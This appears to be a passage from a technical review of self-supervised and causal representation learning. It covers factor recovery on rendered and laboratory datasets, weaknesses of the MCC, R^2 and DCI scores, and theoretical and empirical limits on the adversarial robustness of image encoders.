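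With Barlow Twins in place of InfoNCE, the overall pattern was similar, but the shortcut depended on the weight given to decorrelation in the loss. With small crops and colour distortion, the default weight gave a class accuracy of 0.81 and an $R^2$ of 0.85 for the ground's hue. With the same augmentations, a tenfold higher weight raised class accuracy to 0.99 and lowered the $R^2$ for hue to 0.16.

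Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeated the InfoNCE experiment on more than a million photographs from MPI3D, in which a robot arm moves objects. Colour distortion again removed more information about colour than about position. The $R^2$ was 0.09 for the background's colour, 0.60 for the arm's horizontal position and 1.00 for the camera's height. No encoder recovered the object's shape, but even a supervised network reached only 0.25 on these photographs, which are just 64 by 64 pixels. Combining small crops with colour distortion had removed the background's colour in the rendered scenes, but here its $R^2$ was still 0.75.

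Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care with augmentations in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging, where an augmentation might remove a sign of disease. Discarding style can also lower accuracy, because style may be correlated with the answer. But they note that using only content is provably optimal if style can change adversarially. Here "adversarial" means the worst choice of style factors, such as an unfamiliar ground colour, not pixel perturbations.

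### Pairs that differ in a few factors

Later work on 3DIdent confirms how much the choice of pairs matters. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) make each pair by drawing two random scenes and copying several factors from one to the other. The scenes then share those factors but may differ widely in the rest. The researchers call these pairs natural, by analogy with neighbouring video frames, although making them for 3DIdent requires knowing the true factors.

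Large jumps are a problem for ordinary InfoNCE, which assumes that partners lie close together. If the hue jumps between two views, the encoder can make their representations more similar by dropping it. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called AdaSSL, which describes the change separately. It computes a short code $r$ from both images, and an editing function $t$ uses the code to move the first image's representation towards the second's. In the notation used so far, the loss is

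$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}\big(t(g(x), r),\; g(\tilde{x})\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reg}}(r).$$

The encoder can now keep the hue, because $r$ can account for the jump. Without the second term, $r$ could simply copy the partner's representation, and the encoder would have nothing to learn. A standard identity for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, shows what the penalty should be:

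$$I(g(x);\, g(\tilde{x})) = I(g(x), r;\, g(\tilde{x})) - I(r;\, g(\tilde{x}) \mid g(x)).$$

The aim is to maximise the information that the two representations share. This is the information that the anchor and $r$ together give about the partner, minus what $r$ adds to the anchor's share. One version, AdaSSL-V, penalises an upper bound on this added information. Another, AdaSSL-S, penalises the number of nonzero entries in $r$, on the assumption that natural changes usually affect only a few factors.

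The next table shows $R^2$ from a linear regression and the DCI disentanglement score. DCI is high when each component of the representation helps predict only one factor. AdaGVAE is an older method that learns to reconstruct images from pairs.

| Method | Pairs | $R^2$ | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Augmentations | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| InfoNCE | Natural | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| AdaGVAE, most disentangled setting | Natural | 0.62 | 0.46 |
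| AdaSSL-V, edit by addition | Natural | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| AdaSSL-V, linear edit | Natural | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| AdaSSL-V, edit by a small network | Natural | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| AdaSSL-S | Natural | 0.93 | 0.18 |

Changing the pairs raised the $R^2$ of InfoNCE by 0.48, and the best version of AdaSSL added another 0.11. No method was clearly best on both scores. Zhang and colleagues think simple edits help separate the factors because the changes in this experiment are independent, which encourages each entry of $r$ to describe one of them. If the edit only adds $r$ to the representation, the representation has to use the same axes as $r$. A more flexible edit can translate between different axes, so the representation may still mix the factors.

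They also prove a result that may help explain the poor scores on the sphere in the original 3DIdent experiment. If the factors lie in flat space and the noise between partners is the same everywhere, any encoder that keeps all the factors and maps them onto a sphere produces noise that varies from place to place. The usual similarity function can't represent this varying noise because it implies the same spread around every anchor.

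The advantage was much smaller on photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained encoders on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with annotated attributes, and scored how well a linear classifier predicted the attributes. With weak augmentations, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.27 for InfoNCE with ordinary augmented pairs, 0.55 with natural pairs and 0.58 for AdaSSL-V. With strong augmentations, the scores were 0.60, 0.58 and 0.60, in the same order. Attributes are a rough substitute for true factors, so we can't tell from these scores whether the encoders trained with strong augmentations recovered the causes of the portraits.

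### Scores away from the training data

The scores on 3DIdent and Causal3DIdent are averages over clean test images generated by the same rules as the training images. In tests with artificial factors, Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the factors' distribution. They fitted a linear regression on the original distribution and applied it, without retraining anything, to factors drawn independently with a variance of 5.

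High recovery on familiar data did not guarantee high recovery after the distribution changed. When the noise between partners had a different strength for each factor, InfoNCE with outputs on a sphere scored an $R^2$ of 0.95 on the original distribution but 0.35 on the new one. A variant that estimates the noise separately for each input scored nearly 1.00 and 0.90. In a harder test, where partners differed in several distinct ways, InfoNCE fell from 0.52 to 0.04 and AdaSSL-S from 0.92 to 0.63. A loss that matches the way partners differ therefore helped under this shift, although AdaSSL-S still lost almost a third of its score in the harder test.

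Neither Zimmermann and colleagues nor von Kügelgen and colleagues attacked their encoders. Such an attack would be easy to score on rendered images. One could change each pixel value of a teapot image by at most 8/255, choosing the changes that move the predicted position furthest from the true one, and then recalculate $R^2$. The 96.7% on clean images doesn't limit how far an attack could move the prediction, because it is an average over only images that came from the renderer.

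## Tests on laboratory equipment and realistic simulations, and how recovery is scored

A camera, unlike a renderer, doesn't produce exactly the same image every time the factors are the same. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a laboratory device whose settings they controlled. None consistently recovered the settings, and two also failed on a simple simulation of the device.

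### A light tunnel with five settings

The device is a long chamber with a coloured lamp, a camera, several light sensors and two polarisers, which are filters that pass only light vibrating in one direction. A computer sets the five latent factors, which are the brightnesses of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the polarisers.

The images are much simpler than rendered scenes. Pixel values rise almost in proportion to the lamp's brightness until the camera is overexposed, and the polarisers scale the light by a factor proportional to

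$$\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2) + \beta_0,$$

where the constant $\beta_0$ accounts for light that leaks through even when the polarisers are at right angles. Turning both polarisers by the same amount doesn't change this factor. The separate angles are visible only in reflections from the polarisers' frames, which form a halo around the edge of the image. The halo is enough, because a small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the five settings with an $R^2$ of 0.976.

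The lamp switches on and off 2,000 times a second, and the camera adds noise. The polarisers also change how strong the noise is, so the noise isn't simply added to a perfect image. To measure the effect of these imperfections, Gamella and colleagues repeated every experiment with a deterministic simulator, which computes the sensor readings from formulas and the images with a small neural network.

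The experimenters also chose how the settings depend on each other, so the experiments test assumptions about the mixing function but not about causal structure in nature.

### Three methods and their scores

Contrastive CRL (causal representation learning), by Simon Buchholz and colleagues, learns from interventions. It received six datasets of 10,000 images each, one without interventions and five in which an intervention shifted one of the settings. CITRIS, by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, learns from a sequence of images with a record of which setting, if any, an intervention changed at each step. Neither is self-supervised in the sense used here, because both need information about interventions that the images don't contain.

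Multiview CRL, by Dingling Yao and colleagues, is self-supervised. It uses the Barlow Twins loss to match readings that different instruments took at the same moment, much as other methods match two augmentations of an image. Gamella and colleagues did help it by specifying which components should hold the shared factors.

The table shows the scores of the first two methods, averaged over five runs. For CITRIS, each factor has its own group of components, so $R^2$ should be near 1 for a factor's own group and near 0 for the others.

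| Method and score | Real device | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL, errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, average $R^2$ from a factor's own group | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS, highest $R^2$ from another group | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The results of Multiview CRL depended on which instruments it matched. When it matched camera images with sensors that respond only to the lamp, it recovered the colours fairly well. In one set of runs with the main experiment's batch size and learning rate, the $R^2$ was 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue. It recovered them even though different colour settings can produce similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of its theorem.

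Matching the images with a sensor that measures one polariser's angle should have been easier, because the reading is almost the angle itself. But the $R^2$ for the angle was only about 0.38 for either polariser. The encoder for the angle sensor worked, but the image encoder didn't pick up the angle. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder on labelled data, it recovered both angles with an $R^2$ of 0.993. So the images contained the angles and the network could extract them, but the self-supervised task didn't lead it to do so.

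A shortcut like the ground's colour in Causal3DIdent is a less likely explanation here, because the angle sensor responds only to the angle. The only other clues are settings that happen to be correlated with the angle. Gamella and colleagues suspect that colours are easier to learn because they occupy separate channels of the image.

### Violated assumptions or failed training

Contrastive CRL assumes a deterministic mixing function, and it worked much better when the simulator provided one, which suggests that the real images violate this assumption. Gamella and colleagues think camera noise hides the interventions that the method has to detect. But the simulator also smooths away some details of the halo, so noise isn't the only difference between the two sets of images.

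Different training settings are unlikely to make the method work on the real device, since its recovery score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations. The method also failed when the random terms in the causal model had a nonzero mean, although a constant shift doesn't change which factors cause which.

Multiview CRL and CITRIS did about as badly on the simulator, so the camera can't be the whole problem. Gamella and colleagues describe this as a reproducibility problem. They used the original code wherever they could, reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers and consulted the methods' developers. The published results held up on the original kind of data but not on a new, apparently simple dataset. Other architectures or more data might still help, but Gamella and colleagues conclude that both methods probably failed through a combination of violated assumptions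 and poor optimisation.

The original version of CITRIS chooses among trained models with a score that requires the true factors. Gamella and colleagues considered this unrealistic and left the step out. Scores from intermediate stages of training gave no sign that the omission did any harm.

Although its images contain few objects, the device may also be difficult for a method that has no labels. Gamella and colleagues expect a method that fails on it to fail on more complex systems too, but CITRIS has done well on several visually complex synthetic datasets. In the tunnel, the brightness of the image reveals only the difference between the angles, so an encoder must use the halo to separate them.

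The closest thing to a published reply is an erratum that Gamella and colleagues issued after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of Multiview CRL, and his colleagues. They clarified that different settings of the tunnel produce different images, and corrected a statement about the $R^2$ used to score Multiview CRL. The corrected paper still reports that all three methods fail.

### Simulated people, robots and traffic

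A laboratory device can't easily provide hundreds of different scenes. *CausalVerse* offers about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 simulated scenes, which show people indoors, physical processes, robots and traffic. Its developers define the variables of a scene and their causal graph. They then choose values for some variables at random, compute others from physical laws and render the result with programs such as Blender or Unreal Engine 4. The causal rules in the traffic scenes include social conventions such as stopping at red lights, while those in the images of people are arbitrary.

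Its developers tested four methods on three scenes with still images, without ensuring that the scenes met each method's assumptions. The methods were Contrastive CRL; Sufficient Change, which uses differences between groups of images; Mechanism Sparsity, which favours models with few dependencies between factors; and the multiview content-and-style method of von Kügelgen and colleagues. Only the multiview method learns by matching views of the same scene.

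| Method | Ball on a slope, MCC | $R^2$ | Cylinder on a spring, MCC | $R^2$ | Refracted light, MCC | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient Change | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Multiview | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Contrastive CRL | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Trained on the true factors | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

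Sufficient Change had the highest MCC on the ball and refraction scenes, and Contrastive CRL narrowly beat it on the spring. Mechanism Sparsity came last on every scene, perhaps because nothing in the scenes forces the causal graph to be sparse. The developers say Contrastive CRL's MCC is low because it is designed to recover only blocks of factors. But Gamella and colleagues describe its goal as recovering the individual factors and their graph, and it largely did so on their simulator.

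A high $R^2$ is weaker evidence here than it may seem, because a flexible enough regression could in principle predict the factors from the raw pixels. The comparison includes a supervised upper limit but no untrained encoder, so it doesn't show how much of the $R^2$ comes from training. Mechanism Sparsity's low scores do show that an encoder can lose much of the information about the factors.

Meeting a method's assumptions helped. Sufficient Change needs at least $2n+1$ groups of images if $n$ factors vary between groups, but the original scenes provided only four. When the developers rendered a new spring scene with enough groups, the method's MCC clearly improved. Wrong group labels did much more damage than too few groups. With wrong labels on the images of people, $R^2$ fell to about −6.8, so the squared error was nearly eight times what it would have been if the regression had always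 predicted the average.

Recovery was harder on video, where five methods designed for sequences reached an MCC of only 0.17 to 0.25 on falling objects and 0.19 to 0.25 on a robot scene. IDOL, which favours sparse relations between factors, was best on both. Every method had a higher $R^2$ on the robot scene (0.62 to 0.65) than on the falling objects (0.49 to 0.59). The developers attribute the difference to the small size of the falling objects, which makes their relations over time hard to detect.

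### A high score without recovery

Joshi and colleagues examined recovery scores by constructing representations directly from known factors. They did no training, so any wrong score had to come from the scoring method. A false positive is a high score for a representation that hasn't recovered the factors in the required sense, and a false negative is a low score for one that has.

One of their constructions gives a simple false positive. Suppose the ground's hue $u$ and an animal's hue $v$ both have variance 1 and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9, and both components of the representation equal $u+v$. The representation has lost the difference $u-v$, which determines how well the animal stands out. But each hue correlates with $u+v$ at

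$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}} = \sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.97,$$

so the MCC is 0.97. If the hues were uncorrelated, the same representation would score 0.71.

$R^2$ doesn't detect the loss either. When two hues are strongly correlated, both are close to half their sum, so a linear regression predicts each hue from the sum with an $R^2$ of 0.95. But $R^2$ stays at 1 whatever the correlation for a representation that only mixes the hues, such as $(u+v, u-v)$, so Joshi and colleagues prefer $R^2$ to MCC when factors are correlated.

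MCC can also be high for pure noise. With $m$ random components and $n$ test samples, the best match for each factor has an expected correlation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

Joshi and colleagues advise distrusting MCC if the ratio of components to samples, $m/n$, exceeds 0.1, and report an MCC of about 0.83 for noise at a ratio of 0.5. At that same ratio, however, the formula gives 0.48 for 10 components and 20 samples, but only 0.05 for 4,096 components and 8,192 samples. Their rule is therefore a better guide for very small samples than for large ones. Their other advice, to report the score of a random representation of the same size, works for both small and large samples.

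### A low score despite recovery

MCC can score a factor below 1 even when an encoder has recovered it completely, which could happen with a polariser's angle in the light tunnel. A polariser has the same effect on light after half a turn, so an encoder might store its angle $\theta$ as the pair $(\sin 2\theta, \cos 2\theta)$, which determines any angle between −90 and 90 degrees. If all these angles are equally likely, $\theta$ correlates with $\sin 2\theta$ at only $\sqrt{6}/\pi \approx 0.78$ and with $\cos 2\theta$ at 0. MCC pairs each factor with a single component, so it would give this angle a score of 0.78.

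A linear regression on both numbers does no better, with an $R^2$ of 0.61, while a nonlinear regression reaches an $R^2$ of 1. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over more components, MCC fell further, from about 0.85 with two components per factor to about 0.65 with ten.

This error can't explain the failures of Multiview CRL and CITRIS in the tunnel, because Gamella and colleagues scored both with nonlinear regressions. It is also unlikely to explain Contrastive CRL's failure, because that method had only five components for five factors and had a high MCC on the simulator.

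### Errors of the DCI score

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, one trains a model to predict each factor from the representation and records how important each component is for each prediction. If $p_i$ lists how the importance of component $i$ is divided among $d$ factors, the disentanglement of this component is

$$D_i = 1 - \frac{H(p_i)}{\log d},$$

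where the entropy $H$ is 0 if all the importance belongs to one factor and $\log d$ if every factor has an equal share. With two factors, a 90–10 split gives 0.53 and an even split gives 0. The overall disentanglement score is an average in which important components count for more. Completeness applies the same calculation to the components used for each factor, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

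Joshi and colleagues found errors in both directions:

- A representation that drops factors can have perfect disentanglement and completeness, since a factor that no component predicts has no importance and drops out of the average. Only informativeness has to fall. They prove this for unlimited samples, but give conflicting accounts of whether disentanglement stayed high in their own experiment.
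- When factors were correlated, even moderate mixing brought disentanglement close to 0, although a linear map could still recover every factor.
- For representations that mixed all the factors, disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of components per factor grew from 1.5 to 10, although the factors remained just as mixed.

### Factors that determine each other

A factor is redundant if two or more others together determine it, but none of the scores can detect this. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit, where voltage is current times resistance. A representation that includes current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage, yet the scores count voltage as missing.

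The image scenes in *CausalVerse* contain many such relations. In the spring scene, the cylinder's height and radius determine its mass, and the mass and the spring's stiffness determine how far the spring is compressed, so only three of the five variables are free. Three of the seven variables are free in the ball scene, and two of the three in the refraction scene.

If an encoder stores each free variable in one component and leaves the other components empty, and the benchmark counts every variable, the MCC can't exceed 3/5, 3/7 and 2/3, or 0.60, 0.43 and 0.67. Sufficient Change scored 0.61, 0.44 and 0.68. The match may be a coincidence, and the method can't have recovered the free variables perfectly, because its $R^2$ on the refraction scene was 0.84 rather than close to 1. But an MCC of 0.6 in these scenes isn't evidence that a method has failed to separate the factors. The same problem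 may have lowered the scores in the video scenes by an unknown amount.

MCC can also overstate recovery when factors are missing. Joshi and colleagues used a version that averages only over matched pairs, and it gave a perfect score to a representation that captured just one of ten independent factors.

### Earlier results reconsidered

This criticism does not undermine the best results on 3DIdent. The ten factors vary independently, and Joshi and colleagues consider all three scores reliable in that case if the representation has one component per factor. With 25,000 test images and ten components, noise would give an MCC of only about 0.01.

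The MCC of 77% to 79% on the pedestrian silhouettes of KITTI Masks is weaker evidence of recovery. Pedestrians near the camera usually look larger and stand lower in the frame, and this correlation can raise MCC even if recovery is no better. The advantage of Laplace over Gaussian noise is more trustworthy, because both scores come from the same data. In the simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues where one variable causes the other, the correlation between the variables may also account for part of the MCC close to 1. The comparison between models is again more trustworthy, because those with a wrong graph scored lower on data with the same correlation.

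Contrastive CRL's MCC of 0.891 on the simulated tunnel may also be too high, because the settings were correlated. That correlation would tend to raise its score on the real device too, so the 0.285 it got there is a clear failure.

On 3DIdent, the version of AdaSSL that edits by addition had almost the same DCI disentanglement as AdaGVAE but a much higher $R^2$. DCI disentanglement gives little weight to missing factors, so the similar scores don't mean that the two methods separated the factors of the scene equally well.

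Joshi and colleagues didn't test trained encoders or discrete factors such as object class, so their results don't show how many published scores are wrong. The scores they criticise are still standard. Of the 62 conference papers they reviewed from 2020 to 2025, 25 relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ and two on DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) studies recovery when assumptions hold only approximately. It also uses MCC for individual factors and $R^2$ for groups of factors, on synthetic data built to satisfy its theorems.

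## Why recovering the factors does not by itself prevent adversarial examples

An encoder can get a perfect score on every measure of recovery and still be easy to attack. The theorems and the scores depend only on the combined map $h = g \circ f$, which describes how the encoder treats images that the renderer can produce. An attacker can also use images that the renderer can't produce. Some attacks work even on images that it can produce, because exact recovery can force an encoder to react strongly to small changes.

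### Pixels that never vary

Take a scene with a single factor $z$ and an image of 1,001 values, of which only the first ever varies:

$$x = f(z) = (z, 0, \dots, 0).$$

Compare two linear encoders:

$$g_A(x) = x_1, \qquad g_B(x) = x_1 + 0.01 \sum_{i=2}^{1001} x_i.$$

Both encoders return $z$ exactly for every image in the data, so both have an $R^2$ and an MCC of 1, and any loss that depends only on the representations of these images is the same for both. If $z$ is Gaussian, both are optimal for LeJEPA.

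Now suppose an attacker adds 8/255, or 0.031, to every value in the image. The output of $g_A$ moves by 0.031, while the output of $g_B$ moves by

$$(1 + 0.01 \times 1000) \times \frac{8}{255} = 0.345.$$

With 10,000 unused values instead of 1,000, it would move by 3.2.

Nothing in ordinary training favors $g_A$. Gradient descent changes each weight of a linear encoder in proportion to the value that the weight multiplies, and 1,000 of these values are always 0, so their weights keep their random initial values. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, would gradually bring these weights toward 0, but the recovery theorems don't include it.

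The renderer in this example preserves all distances, so it is an exact local isometry, which is the best case for Buchholz and Schölkopf's approximate recovery theorem. The "robustness" in their paper's title means robustness to slightly wrong assumptions about the data, not to attacks.

Few pixels in real images are constant, but encoders of real images have the same kind of freedom. If the encoder recovers the factors exactly, then $g(f(z)) = z$, and differentiating both sides gives

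$$J_g\, J_f = I.$$

The matrices $J_g$ and $J_f$ contain the partial derivatives of $g$ and $f$. One solution for $J_g$ is the pseudo-inverse $J_f^+$, which maps every direction perpendicular to the data manifold to zero. The other solutions have the form $J_f^+ + N$, where $N$ is any nonzero matrix with $N J_f = 0$. In the example, $N$ contains the weights of 0.01. For the ten continuous factors of the hare scene, $J_g$ has 10 × 150,528 = 1,505,280 entries, and the equation puts only 100 conditions on them.

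In practice, the architecture and the augmentations also restrict $N$. Convolutional networks can represent some functions more easily than others, and crops and colour distortion produce some training images outside the manifold. But these augmentations have only a handful of adjustable settings, so they cover very few of the possible directions. The theorems therefore allow a vulnerable encoder, and only experiments can show whether training produces one.

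### Factors that barely show

Suppose that a factor between −1 and 1 has only a faint effect on a single pixel, whose value, measured from mid-grey, is $x = 0.05z$. The only encoder that recovers $z$ exactly is $g(x) = 20x$. A change of 8/255 moves its estimate by

$$20 \times \frac{8}{255} = 0.63,$$

nearly a third of the factor's range. This is a simple case of the problem that Kilbertus and colleagues raised about inverse functions. The renderer shrinks differences by a factor of 20, so the encoder has to stretch them by the same factor.

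An inexact encoder can't do better than an exact one in the worst case. The attacker can turn the images of $z = -0.63$ and $z = 0.63$ into the same image, $x = 0$, and any estimate from that image is wrong by at least 0.63 for one of the two scenes. If the pixel's response to $z$ were weaker than 8/255, the attacker could make all scenes look the same, and an encoder that ignored $z$ would be as good in the worst case as one that recovered it.

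More pixels don't necessarily help. If a thousand pixels each respond to the factor $z$ with a slope of 0.05, averaging them removes most random noise, but an attacker can shift them all in the same direction and still move the estimate by 0.63. A single pixel with a slope of 1 is more useful, because the same shift moves an estimate based on it by only 0.031.

If $z + 0.63$ is within the factor's range, the encoder's output is arguably correct, because the altered image is exactly what the renderer would have drawn for that value. The usual tests count this output as an error because they compare it with the correct answer for the unaltered image. That is the right standard if someone has tampered with a camera's image, since the scene hasn't changed.

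### Steep representations

Block-identifiability allows the encoder to pass the content through any invertible function, however steep. But if there is only one content factor, the entropy term in the content theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues limits the slope. The output must then be uniform, so the slope at each point must equal the factor's density there, up to sign.

With two or more factors, this limit disappears. Suppose two content factors are uniformly distributed on a unit square, and an encoder recovers them but then rotates each point in a disc around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre and falls to zero at the disc's edge. The distribution stays uniform, and two views with the same content still get the same output, so this encoder is also optimal. Now suppose that, about 0.3 from the centre, the angle increases by 100 radians per unit of distance.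 Moving a point there outwards by 8/255 rotates it by another 3.1 radians, almost half a turn, and its representation moves by 0.63.

A flexible classifier trained on this representation could undo the twist, though a linear one could not. How far a representation moves also depends on its scale, because doubling all outputs doubles every movement. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how large the movement is relative to the distance to the classifier's decision boundary.

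### A margin that guarantees robustness

The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ of an encoder is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose the representation of an image lies at a distance $m$, its *margin*, from the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. Then

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|,$$

so no perturbation smaller than $m/L$ can change the answer.

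For the faint factor, $L = 20$. If $z$ is 0.5 from the boundary, the guaranteed radius is $0.5/20 = 0.025$, which is less than 8/255 (about 0.031). The attack does succeed, because a change of 0.025 is enough to move the estimate to the boundary.

The constant $L$ has to hold for every input the attacker can reach. On the data alone, both $g_A$ and $g_B$ have $L = 1$, which suggests a safe radius of 0.5 for a margin of 0.5. But over all inputs, with perturbations measured by their largest change to any one coordinate, $g_B$ has $L = 11$ and a safe radius of 0.045.

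The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an encoder may be steep only in directions that the classifier ignores or at inputs far from the image in question. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, replace the global constant with the movement around each image. They study encoders that someone trains once and then reuses for new tasks by adding a linear layer $W$, so that the scores for the classes are $Wg(x)$. Their *adversarial sensitivity score* is the average over $n$ images of the largest movement within the budget:

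$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon} \|g(x_i+\delta) - g(x_i)\|_2.$$

They prove that an attack can raise the average loss on these images by at most $C \cdot \|W\| \cdot S$. Here $C$ limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores, and $\|W\|$ measures the size of the linear layer. For the usual classification loss, $C$ is 2 and $\|W\|$ is the length of the longest row of $W$. The proof combines the limit $C$ with the fact that each class score changes by at most the length of its row times how far the representation moves.

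Since the score needs no labels, you can compute it before choosing a task. A low score limits the damage from an attack if the linear layer isn't too large. A high score doesn't prove that a classifier will fail, because the layer may ignore the directions in which the representation moves.

For classification, Nern and colleagues prove that the answer $y$ for an image can't change if

$$\max_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{|(Wg(x))_y - (Wg(x))_j|}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}.$$

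The right-hand side is the margin $m$, the distance from the representation to the nearest boundary between class $y$ and another class $j$.

They tested both results on two encoders that had gone through *adversarial training* (training on attacked images). One was trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the other on ImageNet (a much larger set with 1,000 classes). The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. The new tasks were CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), Intel Image (landscapes and street scenes) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes).

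| Encoder trained on | New task | Sensitivity score | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images that meet the margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

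Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, but so did many that didn't meet it. The bound on the loss was even looser. In the first row it allows an increase of 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 = 8.6, but the measured increase was 0.74. Nern and colleagues also estimated the largest movement with an attack, which may miss the true maximum, so meeting the condition in this experiment doesn't strictly guarantee that an image is robust.

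The ImageNet encoder scored 1.27 on ImageNet but 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Even for an encoder trained to resist attacks, robustness on one set of images doesn't imply robustness on another. Nern and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in data, particularly the enlargement of tiny pictures to ImageNet size.

One of their tests used images with known factors. They trained a small network to predict the orientation of simple shapes from dSprites, a dataset of rendered 64-by-64 images, and then measured its sensitivity to perturbations with a budget of 16/255. The sensitivity score was 23.8 after ordinary training, 29.3 for the untrained network and 2.3 after adversarial training. When the attack limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the ordinarily trained network was more sensitive than the untrained one (3.2 compared with 1.7). Learning to predict a true factor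 did little for robustness in this test. The evidence is limited because the network learned from labels and predicted only one factor, and because the score doesn't correct for differences in the scale of the representations.

### A limit for every classifier

The faint factor was hard to protect because the renderer compressed it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove that a large number of factors can also make a classifier vulnerable, even if it recovers all of them exactly.

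They assume that the $d$ factors are independent standard Gaussians and that the renderer stretches distances by at most a factor $L$ (the Lipschitz constant of the renderer this time). The classifier can be any function at all. If no class contains more than half of the images, the distance $r$ from an image to the nearest rendered image with a different answer satisfies

$$P(r \le \eta) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

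For $\eta = 2L$, the right-hand side is 0.83, so at least 83% of images have a rendered neighbour within $2L$ that gets a different answer.

For example, if a classifier uses only the sign of the first factor, a point's distance to the boundary is $|z_1|$, which is below 2 in about 95% of cases. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other division into two equal halves leaves fewer points near the boundary. The points lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, so if images have the same typical length as the factors and $L = 1$, a change of length 2 is 2% of an image's length with 10,000 factors, 20% with 100 and 63% with ten. The bound therefore doesn't matter for the hare scene, but it could matter for scenes with thousands of factors.

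The theorem covers every change in a classifier's answer, including correct changes. If a classifier labels every rendered image correctly, a nearby image that it labels differently does belong to another class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are hard to fool with small changes, then natural images can't come from a smooth renderer with very many Gaussian factors. One remaining possibility is a renderer that jumps between classes, so that no smooth path leads from a hare to a teapot.

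The same analysis also shows an advantage of recovering the factors. The inequality above simplifies a sharper bound, which gives 95% instead of 83% for two equally common classes and $\eta = 2L$. If the renderer stretches all distances equally, a flat boundary between two classes in the space of factors meets the sharper bound exactly. A linear classifier on linearly recovered factors has such a boundary, so in that case it is as robust as possible against changes that stay on the manifold. A classifier that cuts the space of factors into many disconnected regions has more points near a boundary and is easier to fool.

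Fawzi and colleagues also prove that robustness on the manifold can be extended beyond it. They modify the classifier to find the rendered image nearest to the input and classify that image instead. Suppose an attacker moves a rendered image by a distance $s$. The rendering nearest to the result is at most $s$ away from it, because the original is itself a rendering at that distance. This nearest rendering is therefore at most $2s$ from the original, so the classifier can label the two differently only if $2s$ is at least the on-manifold robustness $r$. The modified classifier thus keeps at least half of its on-manifold robustness against all perturbations.

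Relaxing the search procedure of Kilbertus and colleagues to accept near matches gives the same factor of two. Finding the nearest rendering also avoids the weakness of $g_B$. For the image with 1,000 unused values, it sets those values back to zero, which turns $g_B$ into $g_A$. But the method needs the true renderer and an exact search, which a feed-forward encoder doesn't have.

### Attacks on and off the manifold

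Fawzi and colleagues measured how much attackers gain by leaving the manifold. They trained two networks to generate images from 100 factors, one imitating SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and the other CIFAR-10. They treated each network's outputs as the data manifold. The table shows how large a perturbation was enough to change the classifier's answer for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of an image's typical norm.

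| Images | Classifier | Error rate | On the manifold | Any perturbation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LeNet, two layers | 11% | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.02% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4 |

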